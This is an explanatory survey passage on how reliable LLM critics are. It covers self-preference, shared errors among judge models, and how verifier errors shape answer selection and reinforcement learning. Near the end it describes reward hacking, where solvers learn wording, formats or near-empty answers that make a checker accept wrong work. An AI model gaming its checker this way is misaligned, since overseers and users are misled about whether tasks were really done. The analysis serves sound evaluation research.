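The study covered 37 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families. All date from 2025 or earlier. The problems included mathematics, logic puzzles and factual questions. Critics judged solutions from themselves, from other models in their family, and from models in other families.

Larger critics consistently rejected fewer correct solutions. Their false acceptance rates, which the paper calls false positive rates, did not change consistently with size and often rose. Models that were better at solving problems accepted more wrong solutions written by themselves and their own family, and slightly fewer written by other families. Verifier gain was smallest when models checked their own solutions and largest when they checked solutions from other families.

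Post-training, the further training that turns a base model into a capable assistant or reasoner, had similar effects. It raised Qwen3 models' accuracy as solvers by 35.4% on average. When judging their own solutions, the post-trained models rejected fewer correct ones but accepted more wrong ones. They also became better at judging solutions from other model families.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* attributes this to critics favouring solutions that resemble their own. Across 12 models, critics accepted more wrong solutions when their own solutions to the same problems were similar to the solver's. Many reasoning models also check their work as they write. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions but in 1% to 2% of those by Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. A second check by the same model may add little if it has already overlooked the remaining errors.

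The solver's strength is another possible explanation. When a model checks its own solutions, a stronger critic also means a stronger solver, and Zhou and colleagues found that nearly all critics miss more of a stronger solver's errors. The same applies when a critic from a strong family checks solutions from its own family. Comparisons with other families have the opposite bias, because a critic from a strong family never judges that family's solutions. Even the slight drop in false acceptance in those comparisons could come from errors that are easier to catch.

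*Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) describes another way a larger critic can look better without judging better. The study compared a model's own choice among several answers with the most common answer. On 150 GSM8K questions, the two differed 30 times for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 8 times for a 7-billion-parameter one. When they differed and exactly one was right, the model's choice was right only 12.5% of the time for the smaller model and 20.0% for the larger. The larger model came closer to the accuracy of the most common answer mainly because it chose that answer more often.

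### Critics and solvers from 2026

Newer critics have done better than older ones on some fixed sets of proofs. On *AdvancedMathBench*, GPT-5.5 accepted fewer flawed proofs and rejected fewer valid ones than GPT-5.2.

More reasoning improved GPT-5.5 as a solver but not as a critic. Raising its reasoning setting from "high" to "xhigh" increased its score for writing undergraduate proofs from 53.3 to 64.5, but its detection rate for flawed proofs barely changed, from 73.8% to 73.3%. Longer reasoning did help GPT-5 on Hard2Verify, though that comparison spanned the model's shortest to longest reasoning settings.

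A stronger critic can also catch omissions that a weaker one accepts. Petrov and colleagues examined the 17 solutions on which gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5.4 disagreed and found that GPT-5.4 was right about 13. In 10 of those 13, gpt-oss-120b had accepted a solution that left out an important step. They still used the weaker critic because running GPT-5.4 on their full benchmark would have cost about $4,800.

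A critic can also do very well on one kind of proof and badly on another. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) uses proofs in a simple formal notation. Gemini 3.1 Pro never accepted a wrong proof on this test, whereas it accepted 51% of the flawed proofs in *AdvancedMathBench*, which are in ordinary language. Newer models weren't always better on the formal proofs either. GPT-5.2 scored below GPT-5.1 and rejected 12% of the correct ones. (The paper calls these rejections false positives.)

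*TCS-BENCH* (2026) tests solvers and critics of about the same age on 300 research-level problems in theoretical computer science. In its experiment with Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash, one model critiqued another's proof eight times, and these critiques had an area under the curve of 0.85 to 0.90. A critic with that score would be useful, but under the signal detection model it could still accept about 19% to 23% of wrong proofs and reject the same share of correct ones.

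None of this settles whether critics are improving faster than solvers' errors are becoming harder to detect. One encouraging result from Hard2Verify is that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each accepted a smaller share of their own wrong steps than Claude Sonnet 4 did of its own, even though their errors were harder for Claude to catch than its own. But this comparison covers only three models, all from 2025. A proper test would use several generations of models as both solvers and critics, on the same problems and with the same experts labeling the solutions.

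### Expected scores instead of a single verdict

A critic's written verdict leaves out some of what the model has computed. Before a language model writes a word or number, it gives every possible next token a probability. Suppose a critic rates two solutions from 1 to 5. For one solution, it gives a probability of 60% to a score of 5 and 40% to a score of 4. For the other, it gives 55% to a score of 5 and 45% to a score of 3. If it writes the most likely score, both solutions get a 5. Averaging over the probabilities gives 4.6 and 4.1:

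expected score = sum over all scores of (probability of the score × the score)

*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li et al., 2026) uses this average with 20 possible scores. It also averages over repeated evaluations and over separate criteria, such as whether a program meets the specification and whether its logs show errors. In the main tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared pairs of agent runs, one successful and one failed, on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks.

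With ordinary scores, a single evaluation gave both runs the same score in 26.7% of pairs, while expected scores produced no ties. As the number of scoring tokens rose from 1 to 20, the share of pairs in which the successful run scored higher rose from 73.1% to 77.5%.

Most of this gain seems to come from breaking ties. Kwok and colleagues also report a signal-to-noise ratio, the average difference between the successful and failed runs' scores divided by the standard deviation of that difference. The ratio rose only from 0.775 to 0.799. If the differences followed a bell curve, this would raise the share of correctly ordered pairs from 78.1% to 78.8%, a gain of 0.7 points compared with the actual gain of 4.4.

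Ordinary scores averaged over 16 evaluations support the same conclusion. They reached about 74.7%, with 5.5% of pairs still tied. Ties count as failures because the measure requires the successful run to score higher. Breaking ties at random would have raised the result to about 77.4%, close to the 77.5% for expected scores with the same number of evaluations.

But finer scoring can sometimes recover useful information. In one example, a successful and a failed run both tried to speed up a database query without changing its results. The failed run never compared the two versions of the query on the real database. Over 100 evaluations on a five-point scale, the runs' ordinary scores tied 88 times. Even if the successful run had won the other 12, breaking the ties by coin toss would have put it ahead only about 56 times. The expected score put it ahead 69 times on the same scale and 77 times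 on the 20-point scale. However, this is a single pair that the researchers chose as an illustration.

These tests rank two runs, so they don't measure a false acceptance rate. Someone who has to accept or reject a single solution would still need a cut-off, which expected scores make adjustable, as it is for a process reward model. The method also needs token probabilities, which some developers don't provide, although Kwok and colleagues describe a workaround.

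Using separate criteria also raised accuracy. Each of the three criteria alone gave 75.2% to 76.4%, and averaging them gave 78.3%. Repeating the evaluation helped less and less, because the critic tended to repeat its mistakes on the harder pairs.

### Critics that accept their own errors

*Verification Mirage* tested whether models are especially likely to repeat their own mistakes when they act as critics. Six models with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters answered questions about medical images, then judged whether their own answers were correct. On average, they accepted 71% of the wrong ones. In 27 of the 30 combinations of model and dataset, the false acceptance rate was higher than the false rejection rate.

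A model might accept its own wrong answers because it accepts nearly everything, or because its errors are hard for anyone to notice. To allow for this, the researchers had every model judge wrong answers from all six models, without being told which model had written them. They then fitted a statistical model that accounts for how lenient each critic is and how easily each solver's errors are accepted.

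All six critics were still more likely to accept a wrong answer when it was their own, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times higher. A critic that accepts 60% of other models' errors would accept about 78% of its own at an odds ratio of 2.3 and about 93% at a ratio of 8.5.

When the models answered the question again without seeing their earlier wrong answer, 79% of the new answers matched it or were compatible with it. A critic told to solve the problem before checking a proposed answer may therefore repeat the mistake.

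The paper's method, MirageCheck, worked better by asking a narrower question about answers the critic had already accepted. The model answers the original question again without seeing the accepted answer, then turns any disagreement into a specific question about the image, such as which side a shadow is on. It examines the image with both answers hidden and upholds the accepted answer only if what it sees supports it. This lowered the false acceptance rate by 14.6 percentage points compared with the best alternative that judged independently of the proposed answer, and also improved balanced accuracy.

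These results may not apply to stronger models or longer solutions. On Hard2Verify, a similar adjustment of the nine published false acceptance rates gives an odds ratio of about 0.6, so critics were less likely to accept their own wrong steps than other models'. Claude Sonnet 4 accounts for most of this difference, and three models are too few for a firm estimate. But one recent result on proofs is closer to the medical result. Gemini 3.1 Pro checked its own *TCS-BENCH* proofs repeatedly, and when it accepted a proof, its checks were unanimous 93.4% of the time. Repeating such a check would rarely change the verdict, whether the proof was right or wrong.

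### How much several critics can catch

A second or third critic helps only if it catches errors that the first one misses. Suppose three critics each accept 40% of wrong solutions, and a solution passes only if all three accept it. If their mistakes are independent, the share of wrong solutions that pass is

0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 6.4%

Now suppose that a third of wrong solutions fool every critic, and each critic accepts the others with probability 0.1. The false acceptance rate of a single critic is still 40%:

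1/3 + 2/3 × 0.1 = 40%

But three critics now accept far more wrong solutions together:

1/3 + 2/3 × 0.1³ ≈ 33.4%

The table extends both examples to majority votes and to nine critics. The figures in the last column hold if each critic rejects 10% of correct solutions, independently of the others.

| Rule for accepting a solution | False acceptance, independent errors | False acceptance, shared errors | False rejection |
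|---|---|---|---|
| One critic accepts | 40% | 40% | 10% |
| At least two of three accept | 35.2% | 35.2% | 2.8% |
| All three accept | 6.4% | 33.4% | 27.1% |
| At least five of nine accept | 26.7% | 33.4% | 0.1% |
| All nine accept | 0.03% | 33.3% | 61.3% |

With three critics, a majority vote gives the same false acceptance rate in both cases and lowers that rate only slightly. Its main benefit is that it rejects far fewer correct solutions. If each critic accepts more than half of the wrong solutions, a majority vote can accept more of them than a single check does, as with repeated checks by one critic.

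Requiring unanimity is much more sensitive to shared errors than taking a majority vote. Suppose 60 of a solver's 100 solutions are correct. With one critic, about 77% of the accepted solutions are correct. Requiring three independent critics to agree raises this to about 94%. If the critics share errors as in the example, slightly under 77% of the accepted solutions are correct. Unanimity then removes about 3 of the 16 wrong solutions that one critic accepts, but also about 10 of the 54 correct ones. With the same shared errors, a majority vote gives about 81%.

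The share of correct solutions rejected also depends on how much the critics' mistakes overlap. If all three critics reject exactly the same correct solutions, requiring all three to accept rejects 10% of correct solutions instead of 27%. Stricter checking by a single agent can also reject correct work. Sun's step-by-step method caught all 10 invalid proofs but accepted only 8 of the 11 valid ones.

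GPT-5-mini's repeated checks on Hard2Verify resemble the example with shared errors. A single check accepted 34% of the flawed solutions. About 17% passed 16 checks, but almost none would have if the checks had been independent. These checks all came from one model, though, and critics from different developers might share fewer errors.

### Nine judges and about two effective votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much the errors of different models overlap. The nine judges came from seven model families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, they decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label for each of the 1,000 items was the most common answer among 100 people.

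For every pair of judges, Kohli calculated the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if both judges are wrong on exactly the same items. The average correlation, ρ, then gives the number of effective votes from n judges:

effective votes = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

The average correlation between judges was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to no more than 1/0.39, or about 2.6, independent votes.

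The majority vote of the nine judges was right on 72.0% of the items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Kohli estimates that judges with the same error rates but independent errors would have reached about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

Some of those mistakes may be matters of opinion, since the test deliberately included many items on which people disagree. But the judges were worth only 2.7 votes even on items where at least 80% of people agreed. On RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two responses, they were worth 2.0 votes. Asking the judges to reason before answering made their errors slightly more correlated. Choosing one judge per model family didn't help either.

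Newer models can be more accurate and still share most of their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 RewardBench pairs. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so their three votes gave only as much evidence as about 1.4 independent votes. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, barely better than a single judge.

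The number of effective votes doesn't predict how accurate a group will be. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labelling for e-commerce, 21 combinations of models and prompts amounted to only about 2.6 effective votes, yet the group outperformed every individual judge. The formula for effective votes measures how much chance variation remains in the average of the judges' errors, not how often the majority is right.

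This calculation can also mislead for critics that accept or reject solutions. Suppose 40 of 100 solutions are wrong, and each critic accepts 60% of the wrong solutions and rejects 2.6% of the correct ones. Nearly all of a critic's errors are then on the 40 wrong solutions, so any two critics' errors have a correlation of about 0.42, even if the critics judge wrong solutions independently of each other. Nine such critics would appear to be worth only 2.1 votes, although requiring all nine to agree would let only about 1% of wrong solutions through. Calculating the correlation on wrong solutions alone would show whether the critics share blind spots. Kohli's result doesn't have this weakness, because the judges were worth only 1.9 to 2.4 votes even when the calculation was done separately for each of the three correct labels.

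### Which critics to combine

The evidence for choosing critics from different families is mixed. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* and *Verification Mirage* both support using a critic that differs from the solver. In *SynthAVE*, the errors of judges from the same family had a correlation of 0.53, compared with 0.34 across families. But Kohli found a difference of only 0.05, and the three most similar pairs each combined judges from different families. A critic from another developer may therefore avoid favouring the solver's errors but still make many of the same ones.

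Combining strong and weak models makes their errors more independent, partly because weak models make more errors, but it doesn't always improve their decisions. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* combined six frontier models with five small open ones and found that the group was worth 3.8 independent votes, compared with 1.4 for a group of GPT, Claude and Grok. On RewardBench, the larger group's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the group of three. On a set of pairs about safety, the larger group did better, 71.3% to 68.0%.

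More sophisticated ways of combining judges' votes haven't reliably corrected for the errors judges share. Kohli weighted the judges by accuracy and estimated each judge's typical errors, but these methods recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors. Gupta and Joshi cite another study in which a method that accounts for correlation between judges did help.

All of these measurements of correlation between models come from tasks other than checking solutions, so they can't show how many wrong proofs or programs a group of critics would accept. A user can measure that directly by giving the critics solutions known to be wrong and counting the ones that every critic accepts. In the earlier example, three independent critics would all accept about 6 wrong solutions in 100, and three with shared errors would all accept about 33, so a user could distinguish the two cases with even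 a small set of solutions. The solutions should come from the solver that the critics will check, and the user should also count how many correct solutions the group rejects.

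## What accepted errors do to answer selection and to training

A critic that accepts an error when choosing among many solutions gives someone a wrong answer. If a solver learns from the critic's verdicts, accepting the error can also make the solver more likely to repeat it.

### Sampling until the critic accepts

The simplest way to select a solution is to have the solver keep writing solutions to a problem until the critic accepts one. If every attempt has the same probabilities, the solution that finally passes is as likely to be correct as one that passes a single check. Its chance of being correct is therefore the critic's precision:

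pT ÷ [pT + (1 − p)F]

Here p is the chance that a solution is correct, T the share of correct solutions that the critic accepts, and F its false acceptance rate. The number of attempts isn't in the formula, because further attempts only make it more likely that the critic accepts something. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the chance of ending up with a correct solution after at most N attempts:

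precision × [1 − (1 − A)^N], where A = pT + (1 − p)F

The table uses T = 0.95. The last column shows how often at least one of 16 solutions is correct, whether or not the critic accepts it.

| p | F | 1 attempt | 4 attempts | 16 attempts | No limit | At least one of 16 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.60 | 29% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 99.7% |
| 0.30 | 0.05 | 29% | 70% | 89% | 89% | 99.7% |
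| 0.05 | 0.60 | 5% | 8% | 8% | 8% | 56% |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 5% | 16% | 40% | 50% | 56% |

With the lenient critic, almost all the possible gain comes in the first four attempts. Sixteen attempts at the easier problem nearly always include a correct solution, but the lenient critic usually accepts a wrong one first. The strict critic more than doubles the final success rate on that problem, though it needs more attempts.

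False rejections matter most when there are few attempts. Iyengar analyzed an agent that repaired software and a language-model critic that scored its patches. With one attempt per problem, requiring a score of at least 0.5 lowered the share of problems solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the critic rejected correct patches and the agent had no second try. Using no critic worked better for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

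### When the rates are not constant

The formula applies to a single problem with fixed rates, so it can be badly misleading when used with averages over many problems. Suppose a solver always solves three problems in ten and never solves the other seven. Its average p is 0.3, and for F = 0.05 the formula predicts that 89% of accepted solutions will be correct. But with unlimited attempts, the critic will eventually accept a wrong solution to each of the seven, so only 30% of the accepted solutions will be correct. Even with a limit of 16 attempts per problem, it will accept a wrong solution to 56% of the problems the solver can't solve.

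Real solvers behave somewhat like this. On average, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves a problem in Iyengar's sample from MATH 27% of the time. Ten attempts include a correct solution 61% of the time, compared with 96% if every problem were equally hard, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) used the original tests of HumanEval and MBPP to accept or reject programs, and the extended tests to decide which programs were correct. Accepted programs from weaker models were wrong more often. For several models, the share of accepted programs that were correct was lower than GPT-4o's success rate on a single attempt, so these models couldn't match GPT-4o however many programs they wrote.

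Stroebl and colleagues also gave each correct program a value of 1 and subtracted a penalty for each wrong program that passed the tests. When the penalty was four times the value of a correct program, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models, even with no penalty for computation.

They explain this with a model of easy and hard problems. For Llama 3.1 8B, 58% of problems are easy, with a success rate of 87%, and 42% are hard, with a success rate of 13%. The tests accept every correct program and 25% of wrong ones. As a result, 84% of programs accepted on the first attempt are correct, compared with 58% on the second and 42% on the third. Most easy problems are finished after the first attempt, so later acceptances come mainly from hard ones. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the solver should stop after two attempts.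 If it does ten times as much harm, it's better not to try at all.

The measured decline was much more gradual for some models, including the Code Llama family, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain why. The solvers they tested are out of date, but the limit applies to any solver whose wrong solutions sometimes pass.

The false acceptance rate can also change with the solver. With HumanEval's original tests, Iyengar found that it rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. He presents this as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues, but they measured a different rate. His is the share of wrong programs that pass, which is higher for strong models, whereas theirs is the share of passing programs that are wrong, which is higher for weak ones. Both results can be true. At Iyengar's rates, if GPT-4o were right 90% of the time and Vicuna-7B 10%, about 3% of GPT-4o's accepted programs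 would be wrong, compared with 12% of Vicuna-7B's.

For critics that give scores, part of the change may come from the threshold. Iyengar compared how 19 reward models scored solutions by Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. With one fixed threshold, 16 of them accepted more of the larger model's wrong answers. When he set a separate threshold for each solver so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only nine did, about as many as expected by chance. The larger model's answers scored higher overall, but its wrong answers were generally no harder to distinguish from its correct ones.

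A system can also choose the highest-scoring solution instead of the first one that passes. Its results then depend on how many of the top-scoring solutions are correct. On MATH-500, selecting by a combined score from many critics gave a correct answer 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% when selecting by critics' yes-or-no verdicts. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, selecting by the combined score gave a correct answer only about 43% of the time, compared with 46% to 49% for a single yes-or-no check.

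### How random errors weaken training

In reinforcement learning, the critic's verdict is used as the reward. A common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the solver write a group of solutions to the same problem. Each solution gets a reward of 1 if the critic or another checker accepts it and 0 if not. Training makes solutions with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

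Suppose the checker's errors are random, meaning that they depend only on whether a solution is correct. A correct solution then earns T on average and a wrong one earns F, so the group's average reward is pT + (1 − p)F. Subtracting this average gives:

correct solution: T − [pT + (1 − p)F] = (1 − p)(T − F)

wrong solution: F − [pT + (1 − p)F] = −p(T − F)

A perfect checker has T = 1 and F = 0, so these values would be 1 − p and −p. Random errors therefore multiply the signal by J = T − F, known as Youden's index. The false acceptance rate F affects the signal only through this difference, because giving every solution the same chance of a reward doesn't favour any of them.

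In the first example above, T is 0.95 and F is 0.60, so J is 0.35. With p = 0.3, a correct solution earns 0.245 more than the average reward, compared with 0.70 more under a verifier that makes no errors, and a wrong one earns 0.105 less, compared with 0.30 less. Lowering F to 0.05 raises J to 0.90. GRPO also divides these differences by the standard deviation of the rewards, which adds a factor that depends on p and both error rates.

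Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this implies over a whole training run. If J is positive, correct solutions become more common. If J is zero, the rewards push the solver in no consistent direction, and if it is negative, wrong solutions take over. In their model, a positive J affects how fast the solver improves but not where it ends up. A J of 0.5 roughly doubles the training needed. This assumes that the solver sometimes gets the problem right, since training can't reinforce correct solutions that never appear.

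They tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems, with eight attempts per problem in each group. They first ran the tests on each program, then randomly changed some of the results before using them as rewards. The untrained model solved about 12.8% of 594 separate validation problems on its first attempt. These are the results after training, averaged over five runs:

| J | False acceptance | False rejection | Problems solved |
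|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

Learning changed direction where the theory predicts. The runs were too short to show whether noisy training would eventually catch up with clean training.

At J = 0.3, the model did worse when all the errors were false acceptances than when they were all false rejections. Rad and colleagues connect this with their analysis of late training, but that analysis predicts the opposite, with faster progress when there are no false rejections. Division by the standard deviation may explain the result better. For a problem that the solver gets right 13% of the time, with eight attempts per group, the signal is about a quarter stronger when all the errors are false rejections.

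The gap of 1.4 points comes from one small model, and another experiment found no consistent difference. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained a model with 25 combinations of the two error rates and recorded its highest average test reward for each. The reward was 0.878 with 50% false acceptances and 5% false rejections, and 0.896 with the rates swapped. But with 50% false acceptances and 15% false rejections it was 0.886, higher than the 0.860 with those rates swapped. Most combinations had only one run, and Plesner and colleagues say the differences don't establish that either kind of error is generally preferable.

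### Errors that a solver can learn to produce

A solver can't learn to cause a verifier's random errors, because nothing in the solution makes them more likely. Other errors depend on a feature of the solution, such as its format or a particular phrase. If wrong solutions with that feature earn high rewards, training makes the feature more common.

Suppose the solver is right 30% of the time and the critic accepts 95% of its correct solutions. One solution in 100 is wrong but has a feature that makes the critic always accept it, and the critic accepts 5% of the other wrong solutions. The false acceptance rate F is then about 6%, and J is 0.89. But a wrong solution with the feature earns an average reward of 1, compared with 0.95 for a correct one, so training reinforces both, and the other wrong solutions become rarer. If those disappear, every remaining wrong solution has the feature, so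 F rises to 100% and J falls to −0.05, even though the critic still accepts each kind of solution at the same rate.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this on simple arithmetic tasks with errors they had built into the checker. With a clean checker, the success rate was 85.6%. According to Gupta and Joshi, the rate fell to 0.6% when the checker accepted any answer containing a certain word, and levelled off at 64.3% when it accepted any answer with a certain opening. When the checker accepted answers with such a feature only half the time, the solver didn't learn to use the feature, because those answers received too little reward compared with correct ones. The outcome also depended on how often the solver used the feature before training. Egashira and colleagues conclude that neither the overall error rate nor J reliably predicts the outcome.

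Language-model critics sometimes accept empty or formulaic answers, and Gupta and Joshi describe training runs in which solvers came to write almost nothing else. In another study they cite, researchers trained a solver with a process reward model and found that rephrasing its solutions removed 43% of the gain in reward, so much of the apparent improvement was in the wording. Critics that accept more wrong answers when an explanation sounds plausible could also reward a solver for changes in wording.

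Predictable false rejections are usually less harmful, because a solver can sometimes learn to avoid them while still giving correct answers. When a checker in the arithmetic experiments rejected answers in English, the solver learned to answer in Chinese. But if the checker rejects every correct answer to a class of problems, the solver can't learn from those problems, and its progress stalls.

A critic's error rates can also change during training because the solver's solutions change. Zhou and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of a weak solver's errors and 83% of a stronger solver's. If it accepted 95% of correct solutions from each, J would fall from 0.63 to 0.12. But the comparison used different solvers, and Gupta and Joshi point out that it doesn't directly show what happens as one solver improves through training.

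### Why some training tolerates many errors

Several studies have found that training works well despite heavy noise. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), cited by Gupta and Joshi, reversed all the rewards on a random 40% of questions. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% after clean training. J, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, was 0.2 averaged over all questions, so the rewards still favoured correct answers. When half the questions were reversed, J was zero and the model didn't learn. Plesner and colleagues found that the best validation reward stayed within two points of the clean result when rewards were reversed in up to 15% of groups.

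These results are consistent with the collapses caused by learnable errors. When researchers reverse rewards at random, no feature of a wrong solution consistently earns high rewards, so the errors largely cancel out over many examples. Correct reasoning still earns consistently higher rewards as long as J is positive. A learnable error also gives a wrong solution consistently higher rewards, so more training can reinforce that solution.

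Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested a different kind of error from the studies that found training tolerant of errors, which may explain why their results seem to contradict those studies. They replaced correct answers in the key with wrong answers that the model had given, so the checker rewarded mistakes the model was already inclined to make. Models trained entirely on such labels scored 8% to 10% lower on mathematics tests than models trained on clean ones. This loss was far short of a collapse, perhaps because a wrong answer to one question seldom helps a model earn rewards on another. Earlier work had reported little loss from labels that were supposedly all wrong, but Zhu and Kang found that some of those labels were correct.

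Weak tests can also accept wrong programs without teaching the solver to write more of them. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) used real test suites that missed some bugs to train models from three families. The share of reward from false acceptances didn't grow in any family. Gupta and Joshi report that the weak tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points, while accuracy on separate problems differed by only 0.2. Close to half of the extra reward still went to programs with real bugs, mostly on a few tasks that an audit could have identified beforehand.

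Random errors can also do substantial harm. In experiments by El Mansouri and colleagues, they lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Those runs had a fixed length and a penalty for moving away from the original model. Rad and colleagues show that, with such a penalty, a weaker signal leaves the solver at a lower final accuracy, so longer training alone may not close the gap. Llama-3.1-8B also collapsed when Lv and colleagues reversed 30% of questions, although J was still 0.4.

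The evidence that training tolerates noisy rewards comes from a narrow range of models. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a solver, 44 used a Qwen model. In one of them, completely random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards, but models from other families improved little or got worse. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's earlier training data may have included many of the test problems, so a good MATH-500 score after training on noisy rewards can owe more to that earlier training than to the rewards.

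Experiments that use real critics for rewards are more relevant than those with artificial noise, and their results are less reassuring. Plesner and colleagues obtained a best reward of 0.871 with a critic of 30 billion parameters but only 0.704 with one of 4 billion. In another study in the survey, critics that were at most 81% accurate made a solver worse, while those that were at least 92% accurate improved it. At 81% accuracy, J is usually well above zero, so random errors alone would be unlikely to make the solver worse. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the solver's own work at the start and end of training, and comparing the critic's rewards with those from a more reliable check.
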